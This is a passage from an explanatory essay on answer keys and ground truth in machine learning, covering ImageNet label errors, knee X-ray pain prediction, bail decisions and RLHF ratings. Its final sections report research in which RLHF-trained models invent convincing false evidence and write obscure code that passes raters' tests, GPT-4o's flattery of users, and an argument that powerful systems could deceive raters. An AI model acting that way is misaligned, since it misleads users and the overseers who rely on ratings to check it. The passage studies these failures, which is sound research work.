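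In the most thorough check so far, Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 images. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. About 8% of the images show something from a different category, and about 4% show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the images have more than one right label.

The table compares three of the models tested. GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose OpenAI model, SigLIP2-g learned to match pictures with text, and EVA-02 learned from ImageNet's labels. The last column covers images whose only correct label differs from the original one.

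| Model | Score on original labels | Score on new labels | Score where the original label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |

The new labels raised GPT-5.4's score the most and EVA-02's hardly at all, and in the last column the order reverses, as it did for Northcutt and colleagues. EVA-02 is still far ahead overall, so the old key ranked the two models correctly, but it overstated EVA-02's lead by about five points.

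Errors also spread to tests that other researchers built from ImageNet's images or categories. Volkov and colleagues estimate that, on images where GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g give the same answer, six of these tests have error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as ImageNet's. The estimate assumes that the two models behave the same way on these tests as on ImageNet.

### Correcting a key when a strong model disagrees

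Language models are also scored against faulty answer keys. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published research. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did well on it, and its answers exposed errors in the automatic grading that people had written. Kucharski reports that the model's score had to be raised. Sayash Kapoor, who helped create the test, said that tasks often remain unsolved because of grading bugs, even though agents can do them.

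Fixing a key in this way introduces its own bias. People look hardest at the questions a strong system apparently got wrong, so they find the errors that lowered its score and miss the ones it shares with the key. Suppose a key has 10 errors and the system repeats 4 of them. Reviewing only the system's failures can uncover at most 6, and correcting those can raise its score but not lower it. A fair correction also has to review questions the system apparently got right.

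Volkov and colleagues are having their annotators review their earlier image labels alongside a model's suggestions. An earlier trial showed why both the annotators and the model are useful. On difficult images where GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, disagreed with trained annotators, the annotators accepted its answer about half the time. Volkov and colleagues also warn against letting AI models write the answer keys for tests of AI models, because a high score might then only show that two models learned from similar data.

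### Showing that a model beats its labellers

The square-root upper limit on labellers' accuracy from Xu and colleagues can help show that a model beats the people who labelled a test. If a lower limit on the model's accuracy is higher than that upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average labeller.

The upper limit comes from how often people agree. Suppose two labellers are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂. They agree whenever both are right. If one being right never makes the other less likely to be right, then

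agreement ≥ p₁ × p₂

With many labellers, the average agreement is therefore at least roughly the square of their average accuracy, which gives the square-root limit.

The lower limit on the model's true accuracy is its score, which is how often it matches the majority's answer. The score is misleading only when the majority is wrong, because the model then gains a point for repeating the mistake and loses one for giving the right answer. Xu and colleagues assume that in these cases the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake, so its true accuracy is at least as high as its score.

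They applied this to SNLI, a test with 10,000 pairs of sentences. Five people judged whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Pairs of people agreed about 77% of the time, so their average accuracy was at most about 87.9% (the square root of 0.77). A model called SemBERT matched the majority answer 91.9% of the time, 4 points above that limit.

Could luck explain that lead? The chance that a score on N questions is too high by more than t is at most e^(−2Nt²). Allowing half of the lead for error in the model's score gives

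e^(−2 × 10,000 × 0.02²) = e^(−8) ≈ 0.0003

The chance of a large enough error in the human limit is much smaller still, so Xu and colleagues are 99.97% confident that SemBERT beat the average labeller. Another model led by 3.2 points on a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, but the test had only 1,821 questions, so they are between 47% and 62% confident that it did the same.

Those percentages account only for luck and take the two assumptions for granted. Xu and colleagues tested the assumptions on computer-generated pictures in which people had to pick the most common colour or shape, and both held. On the shape task, when the majority of ten people was wrong, the better of two models was right about 89% of the time. But the models had trained on generated pictures with known contents, so they had no human mistakes to copy, whereas SemBERT learned from people's labels.

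Copying is a real concern on ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues' figures imply that when the original label was wrong and another category was right, EVA-02 repeated the wrong label at least 33% of the time and gave a right one 34% of the time. The second assumption barely holds there, if at all. Xu and colleagues recommend getting some true answers to check the assumptions, which seems essential when a model has learned from the same kind of labels as the key's.

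### Five readers of one comment

The method also needs each question to have one right answer. GoEmotions, the set of emotion labels that Kucharski examined, has 58,000 comments from the website Reddit and 28 emotion categories. One comment reads "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five annotators chose:

- excitement and joy
- approval and relief
- admiration
- gratitude
- approval and desire

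The final data set kept any emotion that at least two annotators had chosen, so it recorded "approval" even though three of the five had not chosen it. A model that learns to answer "approval" has learned the two-vote rule as much as it has learned about emotion. The GoEmotions model did poorly on other emotion data sets until it was trained on many more labels from each new set.

Kucharski suggests three ways to handle such disagreement: copy one named expert, openly make the consensus the target, or predict the whole spread of answers. If the designers want to know how readers interpret the comment, the spread is the right target, and "approval" is just the most common of several reactions. If they want to know what the writer felt, there may well be a right answer that none of the five annotators could see, and the writer's own account would be better evidence than a sixth annotator's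 label.

### Are all answer keys equally good?

Högberg and colleagues give several examples of people constructing a ground truth, including the mushroom data. In another, researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it was right 74% of the time. They then grouped the same terrain into 5 broader types, and a new model reached 92%. The higher score doesn't necessarily mean the second model is better at recognising terrain, because if two kinds of sand become one category, confusing them no longer counts as a mistake. Högberg and colleagues say that neither key is right until someone specifies the use, such as choosing where a rover should land.

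For ImageNet, Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, but people who zoomed in kept finding objects a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognise only from context. The team then limited the labels to objects that a person notices straight away. The share of images with several right labels depends partly on that rule. The team found 33%, while earlier studies found between 11% and 22%.

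People have to choose the question, but as with the mushrooms, some answers to it are better than others. If planners want to know where a rover will sink, and it sinks in terrain labelled "firm", the label was wrong. Högberg and colleagues also describe a catalogue of fresh craters on Mars that included only those with photographs from before and after the impact. Some recent craters probably counted as "not fresh" because nobody had photographed the spot in time, which would make the label false even though it followed the catalogue's definition.

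Högberg and colleagues think some ground truths are better than others, and they want researchers to choose more carefully. They cite a collection of medical scans whose undocumented processing had made the task too easy, so performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans. This drop counts against the collection only if the new scans are better evidence of how well the model works. Their main practical proposal is to build several ground truths for a task and report how the results change. This would show which conclusions depend on the choice of answer key, but it wouldn't establish which key is right.

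### When people's answers are the target

Sometimes designers want to know what people will answer, including their mistakes. For example, someone designing a road sign needs to predict how drivers will read it in fog.

*HumanDec* (Hou, 2026) compared the two kinds of training directly. People had sorted pictures, many of them blurred, noisy or otherwise altered, into 16 categories. Hou trained two versions of each of four models, one on the correct categories and the other on the people's choices. If 60% of viewers called a blurred bear a bear and 40% called it a dog, the second version learned to give those proportions.

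Hou scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave a person's actual answer, so lower scores are better. If someone said "dog", a model that gave "dog" a 40% probability scores 0.9, and one that gave it 5% scores 3.0. On kinds of pictures left out of training, the versions trained on human choices predicted people's answers better than the versions trained on correct labels in 32 of 36 comparisons, and the other four were unclear. The versions trained on correct labels named the object more accurately in 22 comparisons and less accurately in 2.

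The result changed when Hou tested the same models on data from a separate experiment. Models trained on correct labels predicted people's answers better in 29 of 36 comparisons, and the other seven were unclear. One possible reason is that people were right about 78% of the time in the new experiment, compared with about 65% in the training data, so models trained on the first group's answers may have predicted too many mistakes. Hou can't isolate the cause, because the pictures, people and procedure all changed.

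Models trained on human choices kept one advantage in the new experiment. When people made a mistake, these models predicted the exact wrong answer 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points more often. So human answers can be the right target but poor training data if they come from different people or conditions.

### Unlabelled pictures

Unlabeled training data still reflects human choices. Lao (2026) points out in *Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning* that photographers center what they care about, and that people who build data sets decide which pictures to keep. An image search for "tiger" returns mostly standard poses, and cups in search results often have their handles on the right. Training on such pictures gives a model considerable help in learning what counts as an object.

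Lao's evidence includes the DINO models, which learn from unlabelled images. Their ImageNet scores rise as they train on more pictures centred on objects, but drop when they train on more general pictures. These results may reflect the test as much as the models, since people chose ImageNet's pictures because they contained particular objects. A model trained on general scenes might score lower on ImageNet but be better at finding a cup at the edge of a cluttered kitchen. Unlike a labelling error, a picture of a centred tiger doesn't teach the model anything false, but the model may get too little practice with tigers half hidden in grass.

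## Knee X-rays and bail: experts' decisions or later outcomes

An expert's judgement of an X-ray or a defendant can usually be checked against an outcome, such as whether the patient is in pain or whether the defendant returns to court. Developers can train a system on these outcomes instead of on the expert's decisions, as two well-known studies did with knee X-rays and bail hearings.

### Pain that the X-ray grade doesn't explain

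Radiologists use X-rays to grade osteoarthritis damage in the knee on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). The grade is a poor guide to pain. In the test data for *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023), 19% of knees with grade 0 caused significant pain, while 27% of those with grade 4 did not.

Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients, even when their X-rays get the same grade. Researchers had usually concluded that the extra pain came from something outside the knee, such as stress. A team led by the computer scientist Emma Pierson suspected that the grade might not capture something in the joint, since its inventors developed it decades ago on white British patients. The cause affects treatment, because surgery or physiotherapy can help with a damaged joint but won't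 do much about stress.

Pierson and colleagues published their test of this idea in Nature Medicine in 2021. They used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study that X-rayed people aged 45 to 79 year after year and asked them about their knees. The team had 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 4,172 people. Each knee had a pain score from 0 to 100 based on a questionnaire, with lower scores meaning more pain. Black patients scored 10.6 points lower than the others on average.

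### Training on what patients reported

The team took a neural network pretrained on ImageNet's photographs and trained it to predict the pain score from the X-ray, using 25,049 observations of 2,877 patients. The team tested the network on the remaining 1,295 patients, whose data it had not used before settling on a method.

Training reduced the loss

(pain − predicted pain)² + λ Σ (reading − predicted reading)²

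where the sum covers 19 readings by radiologists, including the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, and λ sets how much they count. The radiologists' labels therefore helped the network learn what matters in a knee X-ray, although predicting pain was its main objective.

To see how much of the racial gap each measure of severity could explain, the team fitted the equation

pain score = a + b × (patient is Black) + c × severity

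Here b is the gap that remains between Black patients and others whose knees are equally severe by that measure.

| Measure of severity | Remaining gap in pain score | Share of gap explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's score | 6.1 points | 43% |

The network's share is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 56%, but even the low end is far above the radiologists' 9%. The network's score also explained more of the gap between richer and poorer patients (32% against the radiologists' 16%) and between those with and without a college degree (30% against 8%).

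Neither measure predicts a particular person's knee pain well. The network's score accounts for 16% of the variation in pain and the grade for 10%. A weak predictor can still explain much of a gap between groups, because many of the causes of differences in pain between people are unrelated to race and average out over large numbers.

### Checking for shortcuts

A network might predict pain without finding anything wrong with the knee, for example by recognising from the image that a patient is Black or overweight and lowering the predicted score. Pierson and colleagues found that a one-point difference in the network's score went with a 0.94-point difference in reported pain, or 0.83 points after they accounted for race, income and education. The score also predicted pain better than the grade did among patients of similar weight.

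Those checks show that the score contains information beyond race, but recognising race could still have contributed to the 43%. In a more convincing experiment, the team retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn that they report more pain. Its score still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, or about a fifth of the gap. Networks trained on the same number of patients from a mixed group explained 4.9 times as much as the grade, so including Black patients in the training data helped.

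A network could also predict pain partly by recognising which clinical centre took the X-ray, because patients and their outcomes differ between centres. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, trained a network to identify the centre from X-rays in this collection, and it was right more than 95% of the time. Pierson and colleagues had tested for this shortcut by training on four of the five centres and testing on the fifth, for each centre in turn. On average, their network's score explained 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade, so recognising familiar centres can't account for most of its advantage.

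The network's advantage also didn't come only from using a finer scale than the radiologists. When the team sorted the network's scores into five grades, each with the same number of knees as the matching radiologists' grade, the two sets of grades agreed on only 49% of knees, and the network's grades still predicted pain better. The 19 readings that radiologists had made accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's score, but including them in the analysis hardly changed the score's link with pain. Pierson and colleagues could not identify which features of the knee the network was using.

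Hill and colleagues built their own model from the same collection and got a similar result, with the model accounting for 14% of the variation in pain. Some of their other results are weaker than they look. The model was 96% accurate at identifying knees with a pain score below 50, but it found only 4 of the 472, and predicting that no knee scored below 50 would have been slightly more accurate. It also flagged 56% of the painful knees that radiologists had graded 0, but at a similar threshold it wrongly flagged 39% of all the less painful knees. Together, the two studies are good evidence that X-rays contain some information about pain that the grade leaves out, but they don't show that anyone can yet determine a patient's pain from an X-ray.

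### Why the grades couldn't teach this

As a check on their method, Pierson and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict the radiologists' grades. Its predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in the grades. But even a perfect copy of the grades would have explained only 9% of the racial gap in pain, because the grades themselves explain no more than that.

Averaging out individual mistakes, as the chess models did, wouldn't help much, because radiologists all follow the same scale. If the scale leaves out a feature that causes pain, the grades can't train a network to detect it.

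Patients' pain reports are also human data. People forget how last week felt, and two people with the same pain may rate it differently. Ziad Obermeyer, one of Pierson's coauthors, told Tu Salud that the team trained the algorithm to predict what the patient would say about the pain rather than what the doctor would say about the X-ray. Kelli Allen, who studies racial differences in arthritis pain and wasn't involved in the study, told The Science Writer that asking patients will always be the best way to measure pain.

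The patient's answer is better here because the patient reports a consequence of whatever is wrong with the knee, while the radiologist's grade is what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. The radiologists weren't making mistakes by their own standard, since the scale measures damage to the joint. The mistake was to treat their grade as a measure of everything in the knee that could hurt.

Developers still have a practical reason to train on expert opinion. Every hospital stores X-rays with the radiologist's interpretation, but X-rays paired with patients' pain reports are much harder to find, according to National Academies slides about the study.

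The patients in this study reported their pain at about the time of the X-ray, so training the network didn't require a later outcome. Its score still predicted later pain. Among patients who started with the same level of pain, those whose score was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits.

Pierson and colleagues also estimated how their score could affect eligibility for knee replacement surgery. They counted a knee as potentially eligible if it was very painful and had severe arthritis. Using the network's score instead of the grade to define "severe" raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. They call this analysis speculative, and it is, because being in pain now doesn't show that an operation would help. The relevant outcome is pain after surgery, which nobody can observe in patients who didn't have an operation.

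### Defendants with no outcome

Bail data has the same gap. Millions of times a year, American judges decide whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) asked whether an algorithm could predict better than judges what defendants would do if released. Their model predicted whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the study, which has the same title. The team trained the model on what released defendants had done rather than on the judges' decisions.

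A defendant who is in jail can't miss a court date, so the records contain no outcome for anyone a judge detained. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because people's earlier decisions determine which cases get a label. It would do little harm if judges chose whom to detain at random, but they may see things that aren't in the records. The Bureau of Justice Assistance gives a defendant's demeanour as an example.

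Suppose 100 defendants have identical court files, and the judge releases those who have relatives at the hearing and jails the rest.

| What the judge sees | Defendants | Decision | Would miss court if released | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives present | 60 | Release | 6 | 6 of 60 missed court |
| No relatives present | 40 | Jail | 20 | Nothing |
| Total | 100 | | 26 | 6 of 60 missed court |

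An algorithm that learns from the records will estimate a 10% risk for all 100 people, because their files are the same. The judge will then appear to have jailed 40 low-risk defendants for no reason. If the court released those 40 on the algorithm's advice, 20 would miss court instead of the predicted 4. A million more cases like these wouldn't correct the estimate, because the same kind of decision would determine which outcomes were recorded.

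*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring hidden factors like this makes predictions inaccurate and evaluations misleading. Many methods assume that the records include everything relevant to the decision. Without such an assumption, the records in the example show only that between 6 and 46 of the 100 defendants would miss court if all were released, depending on how many of the 40 jailed defendants would have missed it.

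### Using lenient judges to test an algorithm

Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided the problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. Judges received cases almost at random, so both groups saw similar defendants, and the lenient judges' records include outcomes for some people whom the strict judges would have jailed.

Suppose each judge gets 100 defendants. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 20 miss court. The algorithm picks the 10 riskiest of those 90, and court records show that 8 of them missed court. If the lenient judge had also jailed those 10, each judge would have released 80 people, but 12 of the lenient judge's would have missed court, compared with 15 of the strict judge's. This comparison doesn't require guessing whether jailed defendants would have missed court, because the lenient judge released everyone the algorithm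 picked.

The 10 people whom the lenient judge jailed stay in jail in this test, so it doesn't show how the algorithm would do alone, only how it does when it adds to that judge's decisions. The test also can't evaluate a policy of jailing fewer people than the most lenient judge does, because some of the people released under that policy would have no recorded outcome.

In one of the team's simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. No court had released anyone on the algorithm's advice, however. Estimates for a whole court system also depend on assumptions about defendants whom every judge would have jailed. This is a bigger problem for the estimated reduction in jailing than for the estimated reduction in crime.

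Researchers are still working on those assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of possible results when a judge sees more than the algorithm does, and only for certain ways of counting errors. It gets a single figure only by assuming that the recorded information accounts for the judges' choices and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second assumption is rarely reasonable, because people whom experts easily rule out never get a label. Comparing judges doesn't help with defendants whom every judge jails.

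The experts' agreement might then be the best evidence available. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) proposes combining outcomes with experts' decisions where these are consistent. Its simulations included a version of the selective-labels problem modelled on child-abuse hotlines, where the outcome is known only if a worker decides to follow up a call. The combined method did best in every case except one designed to make it fail. But experts can be consistent because they share the same mistake, and there is no outcome to reveal the mistake in cases they always reject.

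### Patients nobody tested

Emergency doctors face a similar choice when a patient might be having a heart attack. They can order further tests or send the patient home, and a patient who doesn't get the test has no test result. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, compared doctors' choices with an algorithm's estimate of each patient's risk. (Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist, also worked on the knee and bail studies.)

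Mullainathan and Obermeyer found mistakes in both directions. Doctors tested predictably low-risk patients who got no benefit from it, and left untested some predictably high-risk patients, some of whom later suffered serious harm or died. The later health records were necessary because a disagreement between doctor and model doesn't show whether the doctor's decision was right. A doctor who skips the test for a patient the model rates as high-risk may have noticed that the pain comes from a bruised rib.

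Researchers can see whether untested patients later fall ill, which is an advantage over the bail study, where they can't see whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. The later outcome is less precise than a test result, since people can fall ill for other reasons. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore also used the fact that some hospital shifts test more patients than others. Patients don't choose which team is on duty when they fall ill, so comparing similar patients across shifts helps separate the effect of testing from whatever a doctor noticed about a particular patient. The comparison confirmed their findings.

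Financial incentives could explain why doctors test too much, but they don't easily explain why the same doctors also test too little. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors think about risk too simply and give too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain.

Somebody still has to decide what counts as a heart attack in the data. Obermeyer's slides, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, list candidates that include troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and a particular pattern on a heart tracing. Both are physical measurements, but each would give the algorithm a somewhat different target, so choosing between them takes medical judgement.

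### Outcomes that are narrow, late or unfair

Judges may care about more than whether a defendant returns to court. They may worry most about violent crime, or about jailing Black defendants more often than white ones. Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This is good evidence that the algorithm did not do well on one measure by doing badly on others.

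Outcome data can't settle whether courts should predict crime at all, and some people think predicted risk shouldn't decide who goes to jail. Julia Dressel, who has studied software that scores defendants' risk, told Yale Scientific that nobody should lose their liberty before a fair trial. She was praising a New York bail law that took effect in 2020 and released most people arrested for nonviolent crimes, whatever their risk. By one report's estimate, the law would cut the number of people in jail awaiting trial by 43%. That is about as much as the algorithm's best case, but only the algorithm's figure came with a prediction that crime wouldn't rise.

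Outcomes can also take years to arrive. *Structured MOAKS-based MRI features for predicting medial joint space narrowing progression* describes four models that forecast whether the gap between the bones on the inner side of the knee will narrow over 48 months. The researchers used baseline X-rays of 8,260 knees from 4,130 people in the Osteoarthritis Initiative. Researchers starting such a study today would wait four years for their first complete label, and that label would still depend on human readers, who grade the narrowing on both the first and the last X-ray.

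Narrower questions can be answered sooner. Giordano, Arendt-Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *Multifactorial Machine Learning Algorithm Integration of Pain Mechanisms Can Predict the Efficacy*, studied whether a model could predict how well painkillers would work over three weeks for people with arthritic knees. With so short a wait, researchers can collect many results, but they can't tell whether the knee itself is getting worse.

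The fairness objection is harder to answer, because an outcome can be recorded perfectly and still reflect how people treated the patient. A widely used American system chose patients for extra care by predicting their health costs. *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* recounts that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Suppose two people have the same illness, but one sees specialists and costs $10,000 a year, while the other can't get appointments and costs $4,000. Both figures are correct, but a system trained on them will learn to rate the second person as needing less help.

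*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses this case alongside the knee study, where researchers built an algorithm to remedy a disparity. Neither system learned from doctors' opinions. The knee algorithm learned from patients' pain, which was close to what its designers cared about. The other system learned from cost, which was a worse measure because it depended heavily on who could get care.

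Knee replacement surgery, used as an outcome, has the same weakness. *Forecasting knee arthroplasty surgery with deep learning* left the Kellgren–Lawrence grade out of its final model so that the model wouldn't depend on expert assessment. But surgeons operate more often on patients with high grades, and in Pierson and colleagues' data Black patients had lower odds of having knee surgery. A model trained to predict who gets an operation can therefore learn the grade's effects from surgeons' decisions without seeing the grade.

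## Chatbot ratings: what people approve and what they want

When someone asks a chatbot how to word a difficult email, no court record or later diagnosis will show which reply was right. The best evidence is usually what people think of the reply, so developers train chatbots on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The goal is roughly to give users what they want, but the ratings record what raters approve of, often after a quick look.

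### From comparisons to a score

Raters usually compare two replies to the same question and pick the better one. This is easier than giving marks, because one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives every reply a score r. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

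If two replies have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being the one a rater prefers. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Developers adjust the model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the model gave the rater's choice a probability of 73%, and 1.31 if it gave that choice 27%. Only the difference between the two scores affects these probabilities, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A reward model can therefore rank two replies correctly when both are bad.

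The chatbot then writes replies to new questions, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. As with the mathematics models, a penalty with weight β discourages the chatbot from drifting far from its earlier self. If this training works perfectly, it multiplies the odds of giving A rather than B by

e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

If 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, the scores that best fit this are 0.41 apart. With β at 0.1, a chatbot that gave each reply half the time before training will give A 98% of the time afterwards. Training has amplified a mild preference among raters, much as a low temperature made a chess model play the most popular move almost every time.

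### Judging what you couldn't write

The case for ratings is that people can often judge work they couldn't produce. Most diners can't cook a restaurant meal but know when the soup is too salty.

Suppose a chatbot writes a good poem 10% of the time, and a rater approves 90% of good poems and 10% of bad ones. Out of 100 poems, the rater approves 9 good ones and 9 bad ones. If training makes the chatbot write poems like the approved ones, half of its next batch will be good. A second round raises this to 90% and a third to 99%, even if the rater can't write good poems.

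So ratings can make a system better at a task than the people who supply them, as they seem to have done for the summaries that Cunningham describes. The rater doesn't need to be very accurate. Each round multiplies the odds of a good poem by the approval rate for good poems divided by the approval rate for bad ones. If the rater approves good poems more often than bad ones, the system will eventually produce mostly good poems.

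### When mistakes look better than right answers

If the ratio is below 1, the same process makes the chatbot worse. Suppose raters approve 80% of correct answers, 20% of clumsy wrong ones and 85% of polished wrong ones. A chatbot starts out giving all three kinds of answer, and each round of training makes it imitate the answers that raters approved in the previous round.

| Rounds of training | Correct | Clumsy and wrong | Polished and wrong | Approval |
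|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 57% |
| 3 | 80% | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| 10 | 73% | 0% | 27% | 81% |
| 30 | 45% | 0% | 55% | 83% |
| 50 | 19% | 0% | 81% | 84% |

The ratings work very well for three rounds because they remove the clumsy mistakes. After that, they select almost entirely for polished mistakes, which have a five-point advantage, and the chatbot slowly unlearns the right answers. Approval rises throughout, so developers who looked only at ratings would think the chatbot was still improving.

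Hiring more raters doesn't fix this. A majority of three independent raters would approve 90% of the correct answers and 94% of the polished wrong ones. Stopping training early helps, as DeepSeek found with R1, and so does a larger β. But to know when to stop, developers need evidence of correctness other than approval.

### Raters with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect on real people. It used two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (somewhat under 4,000 words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program for a difficult coding problem.

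For the reading task, the team tried two reward models. One was trained on judgments from people who evaluated arguments about such passages with no time limit. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two chatbots. For the coding task, the team had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the team rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as the raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

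New raters then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question. Ten students of computer science or electronics had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
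|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: untimed judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Coding: two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. With the first reward model, the raters ended up being wrong more than half the time.

The raters put at least as much effort into checking the trained models' answers. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more tests. But the answers had changed. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained one did so more convincingly and no longer switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained coding model wrote tangled, hard-to-read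 programs, so the students relied on their tests. In one example, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. Those models were right more often, and misled raters far less often when they were wrong. This is good evidence that the gap between looking right and being right caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

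The experiment used small models, with about 7 billion parameters, and its coding reward only simulated ratings. Raters also had only three minutes to check an argument about a passage that takes most people around 15 minutes to read. More time, or help from another AI, might have narrowed the gap. But Wen and colleagues point out that companies train and advertise their models using ratings from anonymous users who may spend only a minute on each.

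### Flattery

Raters can also reward a chatbot for agreeing with them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI had released the update after a successful trial with a small share of users, even though some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Users' ratings of single replies had not revealed the problem, but people noticed it quickly once they discussed the model with each other.

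More recent work has measured how much users like being agreed with. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they wanted from AI. Naveed and Fain set up four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. They told the "objective" version to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it. They told two others to be mildly or strongly agreeable, and gave the default version no such instructions.

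In a test where a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly agreeable one 8.7%. Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. Participants rated the objective version as significantly less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others, and as less trustworthy than the default.

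The study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the participants discussed matters of opinion, on which the chatbot had no correct answer to give, and the accuracy scores came from a separate test that they never saw. They disliked some mixture of disagreement and tone. Extra flattery didn't seem to help either, since neither agreeable version scored significantly better than the default. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the chatbot's feedback. An AI model graded the final emails, and their quality did not differ significantly between versions, so the more pleasant assistant apparently did no harm on that task.

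In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined three public collections of comparisons to see whether raters' choices teach flattery. They had an AI model grade how strongly each reply agreed with the user. The model's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched people's about 92% of the time. The table gives the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

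| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (website visitors) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate, because a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. This usefully corrects the simpler view that raters just like flattery. But a weak preference in the data can still have a strong effect in training. In HH-RLHF, when one reply was more agreeable than the other, raters chose it 59% of the time. By the earlier formula with β at 0.1, that would be enough to raise a chatbot's rate of agreeable replies from 50% to 97%, if the replies were otherwise equally good. They rarely are, so the real effect should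 be smaller. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model that agreement is rewarded in general.

Flattery has other sources too. When the team had an AI judge reward a small model for qualities such as empathy and supportiveness, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained to play down the same qualities. Even without further training, placing a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

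*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found no substantial trend towards more flattery or agreement. If each new round of ratings made chatbots more flattering, such a trend should appear. But developers now watch for the problem, so the lack of a trend may be better evidence that they can limit flattery than that ratings don't cause it.

### Mistakes regular enough to learn

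Yudkowsky argues that raters make systematic mistakes, so a model that learns to predict their ratings accurately will learn the mistakes too. A reward model that overrates confident answers, as people do, predicts their ratings better than one that doesn't, so training favours it. He adds that even a model that predicted ratings perfectly would be a poor guide for a powerful system, because the system could get high ratings by deceiving the raters.

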